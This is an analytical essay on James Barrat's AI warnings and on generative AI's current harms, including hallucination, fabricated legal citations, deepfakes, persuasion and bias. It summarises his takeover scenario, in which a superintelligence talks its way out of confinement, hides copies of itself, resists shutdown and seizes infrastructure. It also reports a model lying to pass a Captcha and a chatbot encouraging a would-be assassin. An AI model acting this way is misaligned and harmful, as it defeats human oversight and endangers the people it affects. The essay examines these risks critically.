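# James Barrat on hallucination, misinformation and present-day harms of generative AI

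## Barrat's two books on AI and what changed between them

James Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker and author who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In *Our Final Invention* (2013), he warned that people would one day build machines more intelligent than themselves and be unable to control them. He repeats the warning in *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but first makes a case against generative AI, which is already in use. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large collections of data. He objects that it makes up facts, makes convincing fakes easy to produce, and shows racial and gender bias in its output. He has also written that chatbots can harm vulnerable people who confide in them.

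Barrat came to AI from television. *James Barrat* (Macmillan Speakers) lists his films for National Geographic and for PBS, the American public broadcaster, on subjects from the Gospel of Judas (2006) to the Zika and Ebola viruses (2016). He already knew the subject of suicide from his film *Facing Suicide* (2022) when he wrote, a year later, about a suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot.

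He was enthusiastic about AI when he began his first book on it around 2009. In WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), a public television interview from Rochester, New York, he recalled that he had been reading the inventor and AI optimist Ray Kurzweil, and thought of the internet as a giant brain in which intelligence might be emerging. He had in mind "kind of a celebration". His view changed when he went to hear experts speak. They would lecture for 45 minutes on what AI could do, then add in the closing minutes that it might create problems nobody could control. In the interview he called this the "five minute problem"; the chapter in the 2013 book is titled "The two-minute problem".

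Barrat kept coming back to a remark that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made to him. Clarke said that people steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, not the fastest or the strongest. If more intelligent beings come to share the planet with people, "they will steer the future". Barrat quotes this in the interview and in Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, his five-point summary of the 2025 book. The argument is an analogy from a single case, the rise of one species over the others, and it leaves open what a more intelligent machine would try to do. Barrat turned to other people's work for that. He told WXXI that he had originated only some of the ideas in the book, and he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on extinction risk from AI since 2000, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

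### The argument of *Our Final Invention*

The 2013 argument has four steps: machines reach human intelligence, they improve themselves, they acquire drives, and people lose control of them.

Researchers call the machine in the first step artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The AI of 2013 was narrow by comparison: a chess program played chess and did nothing else. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, drew the line in Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, a review of the book. Narrow AI outsmarts people at one thing only, he wrote, so it is not the great worry, whereas a general AI might design still smarter ones. (Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat and that the book cites his research.)

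Barrat bases his view that AGI is possible on the Church–Turing hypothesis, an old idea in computer science that a simple general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. If thinking is such a procedure, a computer can think. This argument appears in a chapter that the website io9 printed as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. It gives a reason to expect AGI at some point, but not a date. For a date, Barrat relied on people in the field. He wrote in the first chapter of *Our Final Invention* that some of them expected human-level AI in a little more than a decade. According to Baum's review, most AI researchers at the time dismissed the idea of an AI takeover.

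The second step comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In 1965, Good argued that if a machine far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Its product is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

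Barrat illustrated the idea with an imaginary AI that its makers call the Busy Child. It rewrites its own program every few minutes, each rewrite makes it 3 per cent more intelligent, and in two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The arithmetic is correct, since growth of 3 per cent, compounded, reaches a factor of a thousand after about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days. But this assumes that the 234th improvement is as large as the first and as quick to find. If each gain were nine tenths of the one before, the machine's intelligence would level off at about a third above where it began. Good's reasoning gives grounds for thinking that a machine could build a better one, but not for estimating how much better or how soon, so it is not enough to settle which of these would happen.

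People who quote Good often leave out his reservations. He called the first such machine the last invention that "man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building it early, but Barrat discovered that Good later took this back. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which his assistant Leslie Pendleton gave to Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The note records an old man's change of opinion and contains no new analysis, but rivalry is also a recurring concern in Barrat's 2025 book, where the rivals are companies instead of nations.

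Omohundro supplied the third step in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. A machine with any goal has reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not then reach the goal. It also has reason to acquire more energy, money and computing power and to become more intelligent, because these would help it do better. It needs no emotion or malice to act this way. In Baum's example, people ask a superintelligence to win at chess and it converts the galaxy into a computer for calculating moves.

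Barrat told WXXI that Omohundro had proved mathematically, from the economic theory of rational agents, that AI will covet resources and resist shutdown. That is too strong, because the theory covers only machines that pursue their goals as consistently as the rational agents of economics, and it doesn't show that people will build such machines. In 2013 nobody had built a highly intelligent one, so the prediction about actual AI rested on theory alone.

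Barrat then turns to the loss of control. The Busy Child's makers disconnect it from the internet before it overtakes them, and Barrat asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner guarded by mice that understand speech. The prisoner would promise them cheese, money, long life and protection from cats, and would need to persuade them only once. A superintelligence that escaped this way could hide copies of itself on other computers and take over electricity and water supplies. It would do this without hatred, as farmers do when they plough under the dens of field mice.

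Barrat reports that theorists can work out the machine's basic drives, but a few pages later he writes that any behaviour people can posit for it is potentially as true as any other. These claims are consistent only if the machine's aims are broadly predictable and its methods are not. In that case, the whole forecast depends on the third step.

In 2013 Barrat wrote of the need to make AI "friendly". This is now usually called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. He said little about how to do it. Baum counted only about half a chapter on remedies and thought this was the book's one real weakness. Baum was also less sure than Barrat that AI would transform the world, but thought even a small chance of this deserved serious attention. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*,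 described Barrat's book as journalism and found Bostrom's clearer and more rigorous.

### Generative AI as a new subject

The Busy Child was confined to an isolated supercomputer, and the question was whether it could talk its way out. In November 2022, however, the company OpenAI made ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose, available to anyone on the internet.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative AI system trained to predict the next piece of text. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. A neural network, a web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections, uses the numbers for all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A reply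 of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds. In *Language & Coding Creativity* (2022), Ermira Murati of OpenAI compared the process to seeing a photograph of the actress Halle Berry, being asked who it is, and filling in the blank with the answer most likely to be correct.

Training sets the connection strengths, which engineers call parameters. Developers give the network an enormous amount of text, have it guess each next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the guesses. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which turns the text predictor into a chatbot. Image generators such as DALL-E learn from captioned pictures.

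The basic procedure doesn't check sentences against the world, so a false statement that resembles true ones can come out as highly probable. This makes hallucination possible, where a model presents a plausible but false or made-up statement as fact. Nobody writes the parameters by hand, either. Large models have billions of them, and an engineer can read every one and still be unable to say why the model gave one answer and not another. Barrat calls such a system a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out but can't explain what happens in between. He had made the same complaint about neural networks in 2013, before ChatGPT brought in an enormous number of ordinary users. He wrote then that the networks' output was unpredictable and that they could therefore never be "truly and verifiably" safe.

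Barrat discussed the new systems in a preface to the July 2023 edition of *Our Final Invention*, which the philosopher John Gray quotes at length in *The human era is ending* (2023). Barrat wrote that GPT-3 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, had many unplanned skills, including programming and poetry. He calls these emergent properties, meaning abilities that nobody programmed but that appear as models grow. He then listed harmful ones. By his account, one model had lied to get past a Captcha, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, and another had contributed to a suicide after "therapy" sessions. Models had also professed love, claimed to have a soul and asked for freedom. Barrat thus treated the useful skills and the harms as results of the same unpredictability, and his 2025 book grew from this view.

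The publicity for his lectures shifted too. A speakers' agency updated Wolfman Productions' *Can we Survive Superintelligence?* after ChatGPT's release. The updated text begins with errors, fake news and biased training data, and later presents the struggle to control superintelligence as the long-term problem.

### The order of *The Intelligence Explosion*

The two books' tables of contents show the change. The 2013 book opens with the Busy Child, an imaginary future machine, and none of its sixteen chapter titles announces a case against the AI then in use. The 2025 book has thirteen chapters between a prologue and an epilogue. The third and fourth are both titled "Under the hood", with the subtitles "always look on the bright side of life" and "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal". The fifth is "Generative AI on trial". The next three chapters cover the intelligence explosion, and the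 one after them covers the alignment problem. Barrat's own summary follows the same order, from fake news, deepfakes (AI-made images, video or voices that pass for real) and hallucination to AGI and superintelligence, and he calls today's AI a preview of the larger danger.

The book also covers copyright, military targeting and jobs. In a published excerpt, Barrat (2025) argues that workers who lose their income to AI will also lose their political influence. He acknowledges that the technology has some benefits. Kirkus Reviews, in its review *The Intelligence Explosion*, mentions medicine, robotics and scientific research, and recommends the book as an introduction. The Publishers Weekly reviewer, in a review also titled *The Intelligence Explosion*, found few opposing views in the book and concluded that it "frightens more than it convinces".

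When WXXI's interviewer asked in May 2026 how the first book had held up, Barrat said he had made one large mistake, which was not expecting private companies to create AGI first. He added that nobody had created it yet. He had expected the National Security Agency or another part of the US government to do so, because of a secret budget that he put at $50 billion. The 2013 book was less one-sided than he remembered. Its first chapter names seven organisations working on systems meant to reach human-level intelligence, and six of them are companies. The seventh is DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The companies that Kirkus Reviews picks out from the 2025 book are Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and only Google was among the earlier six.

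The companies had reason to sell their models, whereas a government laboratory would have had reason to keep its machine secret. As a result, the public was using language models and running into their errors well before anyone had built the AGI that Barrat had set out to warn about.

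## Hallucination: confident answers that are made up

In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, the magazine version of his summary of the 2025 book, Barrat describes hallucination as output that "sounds believable but is wrong or nonsensical". He writes that a chatbot asked about an academic paper might cite a 2019 study by Dr. Leah Wolfe of Stanford University that found improved memory in 73 per cent of people who eat chocolate daily, and might add the journal, volume and issue. Stanford has no Dr. Leah Wolfe, and the study and the percentage are made up. Barrat names no chatbot and gives no date for the conversation, so this hypothetical example illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how often it happens.

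Barrat objects mainly to the tone of these answers. An answer that names a researcher and an issue number looks checked, and he warns that users may cite the made-up study or base decisions on it. He is less explicit about the cause, though he writes that AI has never demonstrated common sense. This points to the familiar explanation that a model predicts words without understanding whether they are true. In *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Shao (2025) makes that argument explicitly and expects hallucinations to persist as long as models work by predicting the next token.

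### Lies, errors and human misinformation

Shao uses the same explanation to separate hallucination from human falsehoods. A liar believes one thing and says another to deceive. People who pass on misinformation often believe it, and researchers trace their mistakes to cognitive bias or to wanting a particular conclusion. A model, in Shao's account, has neither beliefs nor an aim to deceive. This matters for remedies because fact-checks and reminders to think about accuracy often assume a communicator with intentions.

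Shao adopts a broad definition of misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, which makes hallucination one kind of misinformation. In the essay's conclusion, Shao calls hallucination different from misinformation, which is inconsistent unless Shao means only misinformation produced by humans.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count only plausible falsehoods as hallucinations. A misspelled greeting is an error but not a hallucination, because nobody would mistake it for a fact. Some cases are harder to classify. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao treats this as a hallucination, although the software was repeating a joke that a person had written, whereas Dr. Wolfe's study has no such source.

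### Why training produces invented facts

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. A model can learn spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but nothing in a person's name indicates when they were born, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong. Another person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. The model has still learned that sentences about birthdays contain dates, and for a person missing from the text, every date fits equally well.

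The number of facts that appear only once helps to estimate how many are missing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species just once has probably missed many others, and the same reasoning applies to facts in a body of text. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, twelve years before his paper on the intelligence explosion. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts. In full, their result for arbitrary facts of this kind is

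error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model is calibrated. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For s = 20 per cent and a hundred million examples, the terms in E and N together lower the bound by about two percentage points, to 18 per cent for a well-calibrated model.

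A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities to match its training text in a similar way. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would poorly match text in which people state dates.

The paper also has a more general result. Suppose researchers use a model's own probabilities to sort an even mixture of true and false statements. When the model writes statements itself, its error rate will be at least roughly twice the error rate of the sorting. For birthdays the model never encountered, the sorting is wrong half the time. Twice that rate is 100%, so almost every such date the model produces will be wrong.

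These proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates as a result. A follow-up, *Innovation* (2026), points out a limit of the earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, from which the rare-fact result grew. That theory has no separate notion of truth, so if a model is trained on Wikipedia, any statement it produces that is not in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct one. The 2025 paper connects the mathematics to real falsehood by assuming that everything in the training text is valid.

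### Why guessing survives later training

Developers often use the later stage of training to reduce hallucination. They could reward a model for answering "I don't know" when it has little to go on. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details.

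Students face the same incentive in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, guessing scores 0.6 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain.

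Kalai and colleagues propose a rule for setting the cost. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For a threshold of 75 per cent that is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The paper prints 2 at this point, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The same 60 per cent answer does well or badly depending on the cost:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Average score for answering at 60 per cent |
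|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per cent | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50 per cent | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75 per cent | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90 per cent | −3.0 |

They want test-makers to state the threshold in the instructions of established benchmarks instead of creating another special test for hallucination. As long as the main rankings count only right answers, a model that admits uncertainty will rank below an otherwise similar one that always guesses.

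The arithmetic shows that guessing is the best way to score on such tests. The claim that the tests make models guess in ordinary use is an inference about how developers train them, but a reasonable one given how much attention the rankings get. The remedy also depends on models being right about 60 per cent of the time when they are 60 per cent confident. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

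This supports Barrat's view that invented facts come from the statistics of training. It also helps explain the specificity that troubles him, since "September 30" can earn a mark on a test where "sometime in autumn" cannot. But the proof doesn't depend on a lack of understanding or on next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time. Their result applies to any system trained to match the distribution of text, whatever its design.

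They also deny that hallucination is inevitable, except in models that have only been pretrained. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. This counterexample shows that Shao's phrase "structurally inevitable" is too strong. Such a program would be of little use, however, so the practical question is how often a useful system should decline to answer.

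Better models can eliminate some errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. But working step by step cannot recover a birthday that the model never encountered, so it needs to look the date up.

### How often models hallucinate

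Letting a model look things up reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Many legal research tools retrieve documents and then have a model write an answer from them. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that such tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Shao cites a much lower figure from the same year. When researchers asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with a broad, established consensus, it made up only 0.6 per cent of its academic references.

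The two studies set different tasks, so the gap between their results can't be used to rank the systems, but it does fit the prediction that models do best on subjects their training text covers heavily. Both figures come from studies of earlier systems, so neither is a current rate. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 was "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than its predecessors, and newer models have since replaced it. Barrat's warning that models "sometimes" invent things is true at any of these rates, but a user can't tell from it whether to expect one false reference in three or one in two hundred.

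### Invented cases in court

Courts document the harm unusually well, because judges and opposing lawyers look up citations and judges put their findings in writing. In the best-known case, from 2023, two lawyers gave a federal court in Manhattan a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, penalised them for it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving such material. Most of them concern people who represent themselves.

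That count comes from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It stood at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it reached 1,398. Vaquill, a software vendor, found 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. The database grew by about five decisions a day in 2026, whereas courts issued fewer than two a day in 2025.

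Charlotin's database includes decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some where AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Even if the models improve, the total could rise because more people use chatbots or because courts check more carefully.

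Some of the consequences are more serious than embarrassment. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a criminal case and sent the case back. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as users of AI. Specialist software has not prevented such failures. Charlotin's entries for late April include three US cases in which lawyers submitted invented citations and the listed tool was a legal research company's product.

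People do cite sources that don't exist, as Barrat warned, but it is harder to establish whether the confident tone is to blame. Shao cites research in which users based their trust on fluency and apparent authority and often overlooked accuracy, but regards the persuasiveness of hallucinations as speculative until researchers test it. Barrat doesn't mention that specific falsehoods are easier to catch than vague ones. A volume and issue number make Dr. Wolfe's study more convincing, but they also let a reader disprove it in minutes. The lawyers in these cases could have caught the false citations just as quickly by looking up a case name.

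### Do businesses avoid AI because of its failings?

The publisher's description of Barrat's audiobook connects AI's errors and biases to its commercial prospects. It says that only about 5 per cent of US businesses use AI, and that the share is so low because businesses are "aware of its failings". The publisher cites no source.

The number matches early 2024 results from a US Census Bureau survey that goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Using that survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 5.4 per cent in late February 2024. By June 2025, three months before Barrat's book came out, the share was already around 9 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

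The latest figure is 25.0 per cent, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Part of the increase comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the old wording was not meant to capture simple tasks such as drafting emails. But use also grew under the broader question, from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026.

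The Bureau then changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence", formerly AI. This is a new official name for the same software and is unrelated to superintelligence in Barrat's sense. The change made little visible difference to the results, with 24.2 per cent of businesses reporting use in the first survey under the new name.

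The publisher's explanation has less support than its number. Bonney and colleagues also analysed why some firms did not expect to use AI in the following six months. Of these firms, 80.9 per cent said AI was not applicable to their business, and another 7.3 per cent cited not knowing what it could do. Only 6.6 per cent had concerns about privacy and security or about the technology's maturity, the closest of these answers to "failings". Bonney and colleagues suggest that many small businesses, such as barber shops and dry cleaners, may not see a use for AI yet.

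Some firms that ticked "not applicable" may also have doubted AI's reliability. The San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found small firms that had decided against AI and gave accuracy as one of their concerns. The publisher's explanation is true of firms like these, but the Census answers do not support it as the main reason most businesses were not using AI.

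## Deepfakes, misinformation, bias and emotional influence

Barrat worries about deliberate deception as well as hallucination, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In his summary of the 2025 book, he warns that generative AI makes it easy to produce fake news, bogus documents and deepfakes that look and sound authentic, and that authoritarian governments and extremist groups could use it for propaganda. He also objects to bias and to chatbots' influence on vulnerable people, neither of which requires an intent to deceive.

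### Deepfakes

Whether people mistake a deepfake for a real video depends partly on the viewer, so researchers show people a mix of real and fake clips and ask which are which. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of one person speaking to a webcam, at a podium or in a studio, and matched them to 271 real videos. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then judged sets of 30 muted five-second clips. Half the clips in each set were fake. Some came from the new collection and the rest from two older ones.

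The volunteers recognised 52.6 per cent of the new fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the older ones. (The paper's counts for the individual generators work out to 51.1 per cent overall.) The volunteers correctly identified 76.0 per cent of the real clips in the new collection.

The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates this result. Random guessing would label half the fakes as fake, but also half the real clips. The volunteers labelled only 24 per cent of the real clips as fake, and were about twice as likely to label a fake clip that way. Their accuracy averaged 64 per cent across the two kinds of clip, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

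The subtitle does fit one generator, the open-source system LTX 2.3. When it animated the first frame of a real video, the volunteers called the result fake 25.2 per cent of the time, practically the same rate as for real footage. The figure for Grok Imagine clips was 76.5 per cent. A forger can choose the most convincing generator, so the average understates the danger.

A silent five-second clip also gives viewers little evidence to judge by. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognised 72 per cent of deepfake videos and 79 per cent of real ones, and were equally confident about both. *Is this real?* reviews earlier work and gives a range of 58 to 89 per cent for video, while several studies of still faces found people no better than chance.

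Most videos outside a laboratory are real, which makes a viewer's suspicion less reliable than these percentages suggest. Suppose one clip in a hundred is fake and people judge as the volunteers did. Out of 10,000 clips, they would rightly suspect about 53 of the 100 fakes and wrongly suspect 2,376 of the 9,900 real ones. About 98 per cent of the clips they suspected would be real. Convincing fakes therefore also help anyone who wants to dismiss a real recording as fake, a harm that Barrat's summary leaves out.

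Detection software also did poorly on the new clips. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation of real from fake. The detectors scored between 75.6 and 94.3 on an older collection, but only between 44.0 and 69.7 on the new clips.

Some deepfakes do harm even when everyone knows they are fake, so better detection would not help with them. Nudification apps, for example, turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexual images. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban such systems, after an outcry over nude images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced without people's consent, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

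The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Under the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), nobody may sell, put into service or use a system that generates realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the version lawmakers agreed extends to systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such use. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore fall under the ban.

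On the day the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which was under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but regulators may find it easier to act against the companies that lead users to these sites than against the sites themselves. The European Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the tools from spreading.

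### Misinformation and political persuasion

Misinformation can be an honest mistake, whereas disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads to deceive. Propaganda is one-sided material meant to win people over, and it can be entirely true. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Barrat contends that AI is "built on propaganda generation and bias". "Built on" goes too far for chatbots that companies sell as general assistants, but there is good evidence that they can produce propaganda.

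*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale of 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then gave new ratings. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

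The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. In an earlier experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Giving models personal information about the participants added only 0.4 points on average, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies in the experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

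Many of these claims were wrong. The researchers used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and they checked a sample of its ratings against professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

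The researchers then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings:

| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0 per cent | 29.7 per cent |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average setting and between six and seven in the most persuasive setting.

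The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, and accuracy probably fell because a model asked to produce twenty facts for one side of an argument runs short of true ones. Producing false claims for this reason is closer to hallucination than to lying. A campaign that wanted only to persuade would gain nothing by asking for falsehoods, but would have little reason to remove them.

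None of this shows that a chatbot can swing an election, and there are good reasons to think that fear is overstated. The participants were paid, no opponent answered the chatbot, and the researchers measured stated opinions, not votes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments outside a survey. If 2 per cent of voters did, and each moved by ten points, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.2 points. After a month, at the rate of decay in the study, the shift would be less than 0.1 points. Rival campaigns could also cancel some of it with their own chatbots.

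The estimate depends mostly on how many people have such conversations, and that number may not stay small. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, and that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The study also found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Test results therefore give strong support to Barrat's view that AI can change people's opinions, but it is much less certain that AI can change the result of an election.

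### Bias

Bias is a systematic skew in a model's output for or against a group of people. According to the publicity for Barrat's lectures, it comes from biased training data.

A language model's output can be more skewed than its training text, even though nobody chose that result. Suppose that sentences about a doctor in the training text continue with "he" 70 per cent of the time and "she" 30 per cent. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards those shares. If the program then picks words in proportion to their probabilities, its output will be as skewed as the text. But programs often favour the likelier words, because this makes the writing more coherent. One common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises "he" to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. A program that always picks the likeliest word would write "he" every time. Later training can reduce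 the skew, or add to it if the people who rate the answers share a prejudice.

The deepfake detectors show how much training data matters, although their skew concerned software rather than people. All nine were trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, and they did badly on wholly generated video. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one of the new generators, its average score on the other clips rose from 76.0 to 82.3. Retraining it on clips from another new generator instead lowered the score to 72.3. New data can make a system worse, so developers need to test it again after each change.

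To test a model for social bias, an auditor can give it two job applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, repeat this many times, and compare the ratings. Testing an image generator requires a different method, because the auditor must first decide what proportion of men and women it should show. If 45 per cent of a country's doctors are women, the auditor could expect women to make up 45 per cent of the doctors in the images, to match the profession, or 50 per cent, for equal representation. A generator that shows 30 per cent women fails by both standards, but one that shows 50 per cent is biased only by the first.

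Audit results apply to one model and one task, and go out of date when the developer retrains the model. Barrat's claim that AI is built on bias has a well-understood mechanism behind it. But neither the review nor his own summary specifies the groups, the tasks or the size of the bias, so the claim in that form is too general to test.

### Emotional influence

Chatbots can also affect what people feel and intend, especially people who see them as companions. In his May 2026 interview with WXXI, Barrat said that chatbots are "drawing people into suicide, drawing people into homicide". He was leading up to a point about manipulation by a superintelligence, and he named no case. He also said that computers are not sentient. That is consistent with his claim about chatbots, because a chatbot can influence someone who only imagines that it has a mind.

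Courts have examined one such relationship closely. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said that he had come to kill the Queen. A summary of Barrat's book by the company Blinkist says he did this "after a chatbot told him to". The judge's account in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) is different:

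| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and creates one called Sarai |
| 11 December | He writes that he will probably die; Sarai's reply is that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December | He writes that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
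| 22 December | He asks about acting sooner than planned, and the reply reassures him |
| 25 December | Police arrest him |

Chail had made his plan months before he first opened the app, and had owned the crossbow for three weeks. But the chatbot did encourage him. When he told it his purpose, it answered "that's very wise", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and the prosecutor said it appeared to "bolster" his resolve. A psychiatrist for the prosecution also thought it might have reinforced his intentions. Another said that Chail was particularly vulnerable to encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal.

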